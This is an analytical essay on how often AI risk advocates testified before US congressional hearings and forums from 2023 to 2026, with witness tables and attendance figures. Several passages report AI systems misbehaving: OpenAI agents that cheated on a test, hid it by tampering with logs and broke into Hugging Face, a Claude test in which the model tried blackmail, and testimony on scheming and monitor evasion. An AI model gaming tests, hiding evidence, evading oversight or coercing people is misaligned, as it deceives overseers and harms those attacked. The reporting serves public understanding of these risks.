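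That number seems small, but it is compatible with the impression of one listener, who thought in *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing* that the hearing had focused a "surprising amount" on extinction risk and related topics. The post's quotations include the witnesses' opening statements, Blumenthal's own speeches and the exchange about Taiwan, and a single question to the panel could lead to three long answers. The Center for AI Policy, which praised the discussion of existential risk, also noted that the hearing had covered privacy, misinformation and jobs.

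Senators' offices chose what to publicize afterwards. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, lists his subjects as supply chains, jobs sent overseas and big companies' role in smaller AI firms. Even *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, begins with election security. Blumenthal had also opened his questioning with that subject, explaining that there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress".

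Hawley did help the advocates with one question near the end, when he asked each witness to name one or two things Congress should do at once. Russell asked for a regulatory agency and a rule that would take misbehaving systems off the market, and Bengio asked for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. A question like that gives a witness the best chance to put a specific request before someone who writes bills, though it doesn't show that the senator is worried about extinction.

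Blumenthal asked six of the seven questions about catastrophic or very advanced AI at the two hearings. He asked more partly because, as chairman, he could give himself extra rounds, but Hawley had three rounds in July and asked no such questions.

### Seven minutes each at the forums

The Insight Forums had no rounds of questions ordered by party and seniority, and guests generally had less time than hearing witnesses. The forum on doomsday scenarios lasted two hours and had 17 guests. That left an average of about seven minutes each if the hosts did not speak, and less than six if the hosts used 20 minutes. In Schumer's running order, he and Young were to lead the hour on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich the hour on solutions.

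Answers to Schumer's request for a p(doom) took up some of that time, at most eight and a half minutes if each lasted thirty seconds. An even split of the morning would have given the three advocates, Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, about 21 minutes in total.

Except for the first, the other forums allowed only slightly more time per guest. The fourth had 16 guests in two hours, or seven and a half minutes each. The second, where Max Tegmark was one of 21 guests, lasted three hours, or a little over eight and a half minutes each. The first had 22 guests and a planned six hours, or about 16 minutes each.

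Witnesses had more time to speak at hearings. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, Russell spoke for about 21 minutes at the July hearing and Bengio for about 16. Even Saunders, whom most of the senators ignored, had about 13 minutes, nearly twice an even share of the time at the doomsday forum. Leach's total of 15 hours for 21 witnesses works out to 43 minutes of hearing per witness, though senators did some of the talking.

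Speaking time was even only on average. Several people who were in the room at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of airtime. He described how Ukraine had used the software to identify Russian soldiers and how it had helped track down child predators. A labor leader answered that facial recognition had also been used to expose protesters and monitor workers. Miller attributes Ton-That's airtime partly to guests being able to speak more freely than at a hearing, and partly to facial recognition being a big topic that day. There may have been no favoritism, but loose rules help confident speakers, and people who wait their turn may not get to speak.

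Like Dominique Harrison, Mitchell left that forum with more to say. She was there ten months before she testified in the Senate, and would have liked more time on data and consent. When Miller asked which other topics she had wanted to discuss, she wrote "EVERYTHING". At the doomsday forum, some guests thought the group should have spent longer on solutions. That would have suited the advocates, who had come with detailed proposals.

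The hosts could also direct more of the time to particular guests. At the national security forum that followed, Schumer put his first few questions to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, about why the country needed AI for defense and intelligence. Matthew Biggs, the only union leader among the 21 guests, still spoke at length about labor and pushed back when technology companies asked the government to make "big bets" on AI. How much each advocate said at the doomsday forum is unknown because nobody published a transcript.

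### From more than 65 senators to two

The hosts invited the entire Senate to the all-day opening forum, according to The Reporter's *Sen. Young & colleagues hold first AI Insight Forum with tech leaders*. More than 65 senators came, and Schumer did not let them ask questions. Miller's tracker lists the senators, other than the four hosts, who attended at least part of the later forums.

| Date in 2023 | Forum | Senators |
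|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | More than 65 in all |
| 8 November | Elections; privacy and liability | 11 across the two |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 5 |
| 6 December | Doomsday scenarios | 2 |
| 6 December | National security | 5 |

The two at the doomsday forum were Padilla and Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat. Andrew Ng described a "rousing dialogue" in his letter about the forum, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, and named only the four hosts as senators taking part.

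The drop in attendance from 65 senators to a handful had little to do with the subject, since it also affected the forums on elections and copyright, so it doesn't show that senators didn't care about catastrophe. The first forum was new and had Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman in one room. By December the series was ending, and Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported that industry and policymakers were already looking to legislation in 2024.

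The hosts also held the last two forums on the same day, 6 December. A senator with a few hours to spare might have picked one, and more of them picked national security. But sharing a day can't fully explain the low attendance, because the two forums on 8 November also shared a day and drew 11 senators between them, against seven on 6 December. The subject of the less attended December forum probably put some senators off, but a gap of three is too small to confirm that. A clash with a committee meeting that morning could account for the gap.

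Padilla's presence at the forum on doomsday scenarios is weak evidence that he was interested in catastrophe specifically, because he also attended on 8 and 29 November. Klobuchar came on both of those days and to the national security forum, but she missed the one on doomsday scenarios. Apart from the hosts, the only Republican Miller lists at any of the last five forums is Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who attended the one on national security. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon therefore made their case to at most two Republican senators, Rounds and Young, a little over a year before Republicans took control of the Senate.

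Miller described the room that morning as "more-crowded-than-usual", with guests and congressional staff as well as senators. Staff suggest witnesses and draft questions, so reaching many of them may matter more to an advocate than reaching one more senator who attends briefly. Nobody published their names, so it isn't possible to check whether any of them later worked on an AI bill.

The hosts were the most important listeners, since they would write the Senate AI roadmap. Schumer told reporters that the guests had brought a calmer approach than the public warnings about AI's threat to civilization, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. That is an odd description of a group that included Bourgon. Perhaps the guests who put their p(doom) at zero made the stronger impression, or Schumer wanted to reassure the public.

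Attendance at hearings is harder to count because transcripts record only the people who speak. The July hearing began at 3 pm on a Tuesday, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Blumenthal arrived slightly late, less than an hour after getting off a plane. After Blackburn's turn, only Blumenthal and Hawley asked more questions. In September 2024, Blumenthal left for a floor vote, and Hawley presided while Kennedy and Klobuchar asked their questions. Blackburn apologized for running back and forth because there were "so many hearings today".

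After his opening statement, Saunders didn't speak again until Blumenthal had returned from the vote. By then, five of the other six senators had finished their questions. The transcript doesn't show whether any of them stayed to listen. For the rest of the hearing, the only senators who spoke were Blackburn and Blumenthal, the chairman who had invited Saunders.

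## Witnesses at hearings and briefings in 2025 and 2026

When Republicans took over the Senate's committees in January 2025, Blumenthal lost the chairmanship he had used to hold a hearing on human extinction. Hawley became chair of the Judiciary subcommittee on crime, which held hearings on AI companies' use of copyrighted works in July 2025 and on chatbots that September. AI risk advocates rarely appeared as witnesses in the first twenty months of Republican control. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hawley called three of them to a hearing on "rogue AI".

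### Seventeen hearings

The table covers hearings since January 2025 that were about AI or had a witness there to speak about it. It includes only those for which a committee record, written testimony or press report names at least one witness. It leaves out roundtables and the business meetings at which committees vote on bills. An asterisk means others may also have testified.

| Date | Committee | Title or subject | Witnesses | Narrow count |
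|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | House Judiciary, antitrust subcommittee | Examining Trends in Innovation and Competition | Joseph Coniglio (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation), Jessica Melugin (Competitive Enterprise Institute), Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute), Alvaro Bedoya (Federal Trade Commission) | None |
| 8 April 2025 | House Science, research subcommittee | DeepSeek: A Deep Dive | Adam Thierer (R Street Institute)* | None |
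| May 2025 | House Judiciary, courts and AI subcommittee | Protecting Our Edge | Helen Toner (Georgetown University)* | None |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Winning the AI Race | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave) | None |
| 21 May 2025 | House Energy and Commerce, trade subcommittee | AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership | Thierer* | None |
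| 5 June 2025 | House Oversight | The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence | Thierer* | None |
| 25 June 2025 | House China committee | Algorithms and Authoritarians | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Beall |
| September 2025 | House Judiciary, courts and AI subcommittee | Federal override of state AI laws | Thierer, Kevin Frazier (University of Texas), David Bray (Stimson Center)* | None |
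| 17 December 2025 | House Energy and Commerce, oversight subcommittee | Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology | Jassi Pannu (Johns Hopkins University)* | None |
| 17 December 2025 | House Homeland Security, joint hearing | AI and cybersecurity | Royal Hansen (Google)* | None |
| 14 January 2026 | House Science, research subcommittee | Advancing America's AI Action Plan | Michael Kratsios (White House)* | None |
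| 16 April 2026 | House China committee | China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge | Kyle Chan (Brookings Institution), Dmitri Alperovitch (Silverado Policy Accelerator), Yusuf Mahmood (America First Policy Institute) | None |
| 22 April 2026 | Senate Judiciary | Stealth Stealing | Toner* | None |
| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | The AI Security Landscape | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor Security), Matthew Guariglia (Electronic Frontier Foundation) | None |
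| 11 June 2026 | Senate Banking | AI and the American Dream | David Feith (Hudson Institute), Sarah Myers West (AI Now Institute)* | None |
| Late July 2026 | Senate Commerce | AI and telecommunications networks | Asad Ramzanali (Vanderbilt University)* | None |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Rogue AI | Chris Painter (METR), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Paul Ohm (Georgetown University), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos) | Painter, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo |

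The 15 hearings before OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026 had 31 named seats. An AI risk advocate held one of them, or 3%, close to the 2.4% at the Insight Forums. The wide count adds one seat each for Altman and Clark and two for Toner, for a total of five, or 16%. Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum is a borderline case, because the Forum works on severe risks but belongs to the companies that build the models.

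These figures are rough because only five of the 15 hearings have complete witness lists. The partial lists probably favor people from think tanks with busy press offices, since witnesses are easier to trace when their employers publicize their appearances, and an advocate could be missing. At the five hearings with complete lists, an advocate held one of the 18 seats (6%).

None of the five advocates who appeared in 2023 or 2024 (Bengio, Bourgon, Russell, Saunders and Tegmark) is among the named witnesses for 2025 and 2026, and committees heard the same warning from new people.

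### Competition with China, state laws and schools

The online tracker *Hearings* lists 40 committee meetings between March 2025 and May 2026 with AI in the title or in the committee's name. Some were not about AI, such as a hearing on the stone slab industry, which is included because one House Judiciary subcommittee covers both AI and intellectual property. Excluding those and the business meetings leaves 25 hearings about AI. Six belonged to a series on jobs, training and schools called "Building an AI-Ready America", and five were about China or winning the AI race. Others covered health care, electricity, chatbots and copyright. One concerned biosecurity, but none of the titles refers to AI escaping human control. The tracker is incomplete, however, and omits the House China committee's June 2025 hearing, where members discussed that possibility.

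In the table, six of the 15 hearings before the disclosure were about China or American leadership, and two were about state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published an account of three of the hearings by its analyst Adam Thierer, who had testified at each. The April 2025 hearing was a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable R1 model had surprised Washington in January. Thierer told the subcommittee that China could export censorship and surveillance through its AI products. He offered an eight-part plan to beat China, which included a federal override of state AI rules. He concluded from the hearing that winning an "AI Cold War" had become a top concern in Congress.

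At the May hearing of the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, Thierer argued that American developers risked being constrained by both European regulation and state laws. According to the committee's memo, there were more than 1,000 AI bills in the states in the first four months of 2025. Thierer asked for a "learning period moratorium" on excessive regulation. Congress was then considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

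Thierer testified again in September, when the House Judiciary subcommittee debated the same question. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that all the Republicans' witnesses wanted federal law to override state law, and that Thierer suggested overriding state rules on the most advanced models as one option. Those are the state rules that matter most to AI risk advocates. The hearing brought his total to four of the 31 named seats, while all the advocates together had one.

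When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, the Commerce Committee put him on a panel with the president of Microsoft and the heads of a chip designer and a cloud company. The panel had nobody from outside the industry, whereas in 2023 he had sat beside a critic, Gary Marcus.

By then, "existential" was also being used to describe the threat of failing to innovate. At a Senate hearing that spring on AI and the military, witnesses warned that the pursuit of AGI could create tensions like those of the nuclear arms race. The National Law Review summed up the message as "innovate or face an existential threat". At the House Judiciary hearing of 2 April, the older warning that AI itself could threaten civilization came up only in a written submission, as far as the record shows. According to POPVOX's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, submitted a 2023 news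 article in which Musk called AI one of the biggest risks to civilization.

Some subjects that advocates had raised in 2023 later got their own hearings, with different experts. Amodei had warned senators about biological weapons in July 2023. When a House subcommittee examined AI and biosecurity in December 2025, it heard from Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (Pannu, 2025) begins with what AI could do for medicine. Both counts exclude her because her field is health security, although she was there to discuss one of the advocates' main fears. On the same day, Google's witness told a House Homeland Security hearing that an internal team constantly attacks the company's Gemini models to find weaknesses (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025).

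Kratsios spoke for the company Scale AI at a House Science Committee hearing in 2023. He returned to the committee in January 2026 as the White House's science and technology director to discuss the president's plan for AI, according to the committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

Some advocates still focused on present harms. Myers West, who had complained in 2023 about Congress's closeness to Altman, testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. The hearing's title ended with "American Dominance", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Myers West warned that heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure could hurt pensions, jobs and access to credit if the boom ended badly. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) describes export controls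 on AI chips as the hearing's central topic. Feith, a former National Security Council official, told Elizabeth Warren that he was "very worried" about advanced chips reaching China.

*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the four witnesses at a House hearing held a week earlier. One came from Google, another came from the organization that represents the leading developers on safety, and none was an independent advocate.

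### Beall and Toner at hearings about China

The main exception was the House China committee's hearing of 25 June 2025, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) lists Clark, Beall and a defense analyst, Mahnken, as witnesses. The narrow count includes Beall because his organization, the AI Policy Network, exists to make Congress prepare for AGI. The notice went out under the name of the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, but either party could have proposed Beall, since the majority usually sends the invitations for both.

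Beall was one of three witnesses. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, said his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. She asked him whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether that could result in an AI that no state controlled. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Beall that the day's testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of Johnson's colleagues.

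*Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes or describes seven members, three Republicans and four Democrats, who raised AGI, loss of control or safety checks. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present, eight from each party, so nearly half of those present raised the advocates' subject. At the Judiciary hearing of July 2023, only Blumenthal asked questions that were clearly about catastrophe.

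Clark (2025) said in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that the United States could win the race to powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough without safety. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked him about a test by his company, Anthropic, in which its model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark answered that safety testing might reduce such dangers. Dunn said he was "not sure I feel a lot better", according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also relays the view that this was the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held.

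That may be right, though people who worry about AI risk had been almost as pleased with the hearing of July 2023. Transformer was cautious for the same reason, and pointed out that Congress was still pursuing a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that week. Beall's hearing is fairly good evidence that an advocate could get the attention of both parties. It is weaker evidence that he changed anyone's mind, because Dunn's question came from Anthropic's published research and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, already knew enough to ask about AI that automates AI research.

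In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) adapted a statement she had given to a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025. Both hearings were about the theft of American technology. Most of her April 2026 testimony explains distillation, which is training a weaker AI model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with its models to do this. Toner thought distillation gave Chinese developers a real boost but was probably not the main reason they kept up.

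Then came a section that she headed "An Aside". It argued that Congress had little idea what the leading companies were building, and proposed that they disclose five kinds of information:

- the results of tests of their models' abilities and risks
- the goals that they train their models to pursue
- their reasons for thinking their precautions are good enough
- how far AI is already automating their own research
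- employees' concerns about public safety, with legal protection for those who report them

Toner argued that hardly any of this overlapped with the trade secrets that the committee wanted to protect, and that such secrets "must not be used as an excuse" for keeping the public in the dark. She said that many researchers and chief executives expect AI research done by AI to become self-reinforcing, and that this prospect underlies some experts' greatest fears of catastrophe. She also praised the whistleblower bill of the committee's chairman, Charles Grassley. Committees had now heard her three times in twenty months, counting the insiders' hearing of 2024. Repeat invitations are one sign of influence, but she was invited back for her knowledge of China rather than for her safety proposals.

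Members also discussed catastrophe outside formal hearings. On 16 April 2026, the day the House China committee heard from Chan, Alperovitch and Mahmood (listed in *Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement*), a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, the discussion "took a turn toward the existential" as members described worries ranging from government data in chatbots to military AI that might refuse, on moral grounds, to let forces use lethal weapons.

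### From the break-in to a private briefing

Congress first responded to the break-in a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Ramzanali about Hugging Face. According to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, he answered that government experts on biology and nuclear weapons should test models before release. He said a voluntary system in which companies certify themselves was out of proportion to the danger. Bengio and Bourgon had made related arguments in December 2023. The hearing did not involve an advocate, and Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist, is in neither count.

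The Senate then went into summer recess until 14 September. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, described lawmakers focused on other matters as the bad news accumulated. Reuters had just reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that company officials had known for weeks.

On 10 September, four days before the recess ended, Hawley opened an investigation through his Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reported that his letter to Altman contained 16 questions, a broad request for documents and a deadline of 1 October. He called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking stronger action once its researchers knew the agents were out of control. He also objected to redactions in the company's incident report and to the limits on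 the outside investigators. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, quotes him as saying the investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack.

In the letter, Hawley wrote that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science and had replied to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Their estimates reached Hawley through social media, not a hearing. Because the three were company staff, they belong only in the wide count, if at all.

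The posts probably affected the letter's wording and timing more than its purpose. Hawley had wanted to make AI companies liable for harm since 2023, and he asked Altman who would be held liable "when AI goes rogue". Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote to Altman on the same day and asked him to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Two unrelated letters on one day suggest that the incident itself was the main reason for both.

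Bernie Sanders was in the minority and could not call an AI hearing, so on 29 April 2026 he hosted a public discussion with American and Chinese scientists. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized him for including the Chinese scientists, and Sanders replied that President Trump was willing to sit down with Xi Jinping, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panelists thought the gravest warnings were not overstated. Tegmark said the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI was probably "a lot higher than 20%". Sanders complained that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat, despite Schumer's doomsday forum and Blumenthal's hearings.

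Sanders's private briefing followed on 16 September, two days after the Senate came back. The announced speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra. All three fit the narrow count, although Cotra was there because she had investigated the break-in. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The Senate's first forum, three years earlier, had included several chief executives and no AI risk advocate. The speakers at this briefing were all advocates, but a single senator had chosen them.

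Sanders presented the briefing as bipartisan. The advance reports name no other senator, so outsiders can't tell how many senators heard Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra speak, or whether any of those senators were Republicans.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Two weeks later, advocates made up most of the panel at a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the hearing began at 2:30 pm on 30 September. Hawley's subcommittee handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so its connection to the subject was even less obvious than that of Blumenthal's subcommittee.

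Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo held three of the five seats. Two of their organizations, METR and Apollo Research, test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and the third, the AI Futures Project, forecasts how AI will develop. Kokotajlo worked on forecasts at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, partly because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. The other two witnesses were Ohm, a law professor, and Gaudette, whose company, Dragos, protects industrial control systems.

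In 2023 Bengio and Russell had testified mostly about systems that did not exist yet, but Painter could describe an attack that had already happened. According to his figures, reported by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, OpenAI started about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity test, roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked out how to cheat on the test and then spent days hiding it, including by trying to interfere with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

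His main request was for companies to tell the public more about what their models can do and about incidents like this one (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The request addressed a concern of Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who feared that policymakers did not know how many such incidents there had been because companies might never report many of them.

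Hobbhahn asked for more intrusive measures. He called the recent incidents "warning shots" and told the senators that researchers already see "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while it pursues some other goal. Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, so a good test result means less than it used to. He wanted the law to require "embedded evaluations". According to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, qualified independent researchers would have the same access as employees and would test a model throughout its development. Companies would also have to monitor their models during training and use, and keep records of the models' reasoning in a form that people can read.

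Kokotajlo went further than the other two. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the text of his five-minute statement. He said that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that these companies are now training it to do the rest of the research. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they did, he said, people would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was going on.

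He said spotting misbehavior would get harder because AI systems can increasingly detect when people are watching, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence. He pointed out that the agents in the break-in had reasonable scores on alignment tests beforehand.

Kokotajlo asked for more transparency from AI companies and for computing power to be moved away from the race to automate AI research. METR had been allowed to investigate only one incident, with six days on OpenAI's premises, which he compared to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He wanted companies to give outsiders their incident logs, figures on how much computing power goes to safety research, and data that would help to predict progress. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic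 each used about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. He wanted the government to step in because the companies had talked about slowing down but had not done so.

This is the closest any of the three came to the pause that Blumenthal had dismissed in 2023. One practical advantage over a general pause is that the companies could keep selling their products, which Kokotajlo argued the freed computing power would make cheaper. But it would be hard to enforce, since a company could label much the same work as product development, and that may be why he put transparency first.

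The other two witnesses stayed closer to existing law. Ohm thought consumer protection rules and state negligence law might already cover some of the damage, but that the cases would be confusing. Hacking laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent does the hacking. He proposed holding developers strictly liable, without proof of fault, when an agent's cyberattack causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested letting victims sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

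Gaudette said that AI was speeding up existing kinds of attacks on industrial systems more than creating new kinds. He gave the example of an attack in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system steered the attacker toward a water utility's controls and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He asked for better sharing of threat information and a clear federal contact for companies under attack.

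Hawley was most interested in liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, and he was preparing a bill to that effect. He told the hearing that he was unsure whether AI would lead to extinction but was deeply worried about cyberattacks. The most useful witness on liability was therefore Ohm, who is not an AI risk advocate. The advocates supplied the facts about the break-in and reasons to expect worse. Their testimony helped Hawley's case, which is different from persuading him to limit how fast companies develop AI.

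Other senators took up parts of what the advocates wanted. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about transparency and rules for reporting incidents, according to Roll Call. Kim said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments were not enough. Blumenthal came to promote a program of government tests for advanced AI. Liu and Roll Call together name eight senators who spoke, four from each party, whereas the doomsday forum of 2023 had reached at most two Republicans.

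### The argument about China

Most of the resistance to the advocates was based on competition with China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but also continued development: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage unless China accepted similar limits. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

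Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought the premise was wrong. He said China has severely restricted the internet and social media, and asked why it would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so tightly. This is a good point about the use of AI agents inside China, but it does less to answer Peters, who worried that China would keep building more capable systems, perhaps under close guard.

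Kokotajlo instead answered that slowing frontier AI development in America would also slow it in China. Toner's April testimony gives this some support, since Chinese companies that train on American models have less to copy if those models improve more slowly. But she also warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft, and described China's AI scientists as "genuinely innovative". Slowing American development would probably slow China's only partly, so a senator in Peters's position could accept this and still hesitate.

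Gallego also asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not reliably follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. A year earlier, researchers had found that they could not fully understand one OpenAI model's reasoning, which was partly not in English. Gallego asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such a system. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. He said developers could train other models to interpret the language, but he called that "very brittle".

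The exchange was short, but it differed from most of the questioning in 2023 and 2024. A senator asked an advocate by name about loss of control, got a specific answer and followed it up, which nobody had done with Saunders two years before.

### Altman's refusal

Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers.

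Some of Altman's access had been arranged much earlier. In late July, within days of the disclosure, he was due to visit Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Warner had invited both Altman and Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that week and that Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, and six weeks earlier the Senate Banking Committee had been debating how to keep such chips out of China.

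An AI company's head can therefore be missing from a witness list and still have plenty of access. In a private meeting, Altman would face one senator, without an oath, a transcript or a rival witness. At the hearing, he would have faced Hawley on camera, next to a former employee who had resigned in protest. Three advocates appeared publicly before at least eight senators that afternoon. A hearing was more useful to the advocates than to a company head because they had fewer other ways to reach senators.

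In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that advocacy groups as well as AI companies were giving congressional staff feedback on a draft safety bill. Meeting counts for the two sides would be a better measure of their relative access than any witness list, but neither the companies nor the advocates have to publish a log of their meetings with Congress. OpenAI's "dozens" is the company's own figure, which it gave to show that it was not avoiding scrutiny.

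The day before the hearing, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives at a closed-door event where the companies signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Hawley complained that the executives admitted to a serious problem with their products and then asked for an exemption from antitrust law. "No, to (AI companies) writing regulations," he said.

As of December 2026, Hawley still chairs the subcommittee. He will lose the position in January, when Democrats take over the Senate's committees. Kim, Cantwell and Warren, now the senior Democrats on the panels that heard from Painter, Ramzanali and Myers West, will then be able to call hearings themselves.

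## Why the choice of witnesses changed

AI risk advocates were scarce at hearings in 2025 and the first half of 2026, then took three of the five seats at Hawley's hearing in September. Possible reasons for these changes include which party runs the committees, who chairs them, how familiar AI has become, the damage that FTX and the OpenAI board crisis did to the advocates' reputation, and events such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

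The table gives the narrow count for the hearings with named witnesses. It leaves out the Insight Forums and Sanders's briefing, which no committee held.

| Period | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 3 of 25 seats (Democratic control) | 0 of 9 (Republican control) |
| January 2025 to 21 July 2026 | 0 of 7 (Republican) | 1 of 25 (Republican) |
| Late July to September 2026 | 3 of 6 (Republican) | No hearing in the sample |

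The House figure for 2025 and 2026 includes Ylli Bajraktari, a guest at the national security forum. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) lists him as a witness at the June 2025 Oversight hearing.

Advocates held three of 34 seats through 2024 and one of 32 afterward, a fall that could be due to chance. If four advocates were placed at random in those 66 seats, three or more would land in the earlier period about one time in three. All three of the advocates' earlier seats were in Blumenthal's series, which ended when he lost his chairmanship. The jump in September 2026 is harder to attribute to chance, because one hearing had almost as many advocates as all the others together.

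### Party control

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025 but controlled the House throughout the period. If party control explains the change, the Senate's panels should look different after that date and the House's should not. Advocates' share of Senate witnesses did fall to zero, but only seven Senate witnesses from after that date are named in the record. At the earlier rate of 12%, there would be about a 40% chance that none of the seven was an advocate.

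Democratic control didn't help the advocates much outside Blumenthal's subcommittee either. The Democratic-run Senate Commerce hearing of September 2023 had no advocates among its four witnesses, and the two Republican-run House hearings had none among nine. Some Democrats did have existential risk in mind. At another Republican-run House hearing that year, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, listed misinformation, discrimination and cybersecurity, then mentioned that some people had "posited existential risks" (transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on AI*).

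Republican chairs changed the hearing topics to ones that didn't call for AI risk advocates, so they had no need to turn any away. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025) records a subcommittee hearing on the president's AI plan. The same subcommittee held "Less Hype, More Help" in March 2026, where industry witnesses talked about health care and manufacturing, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

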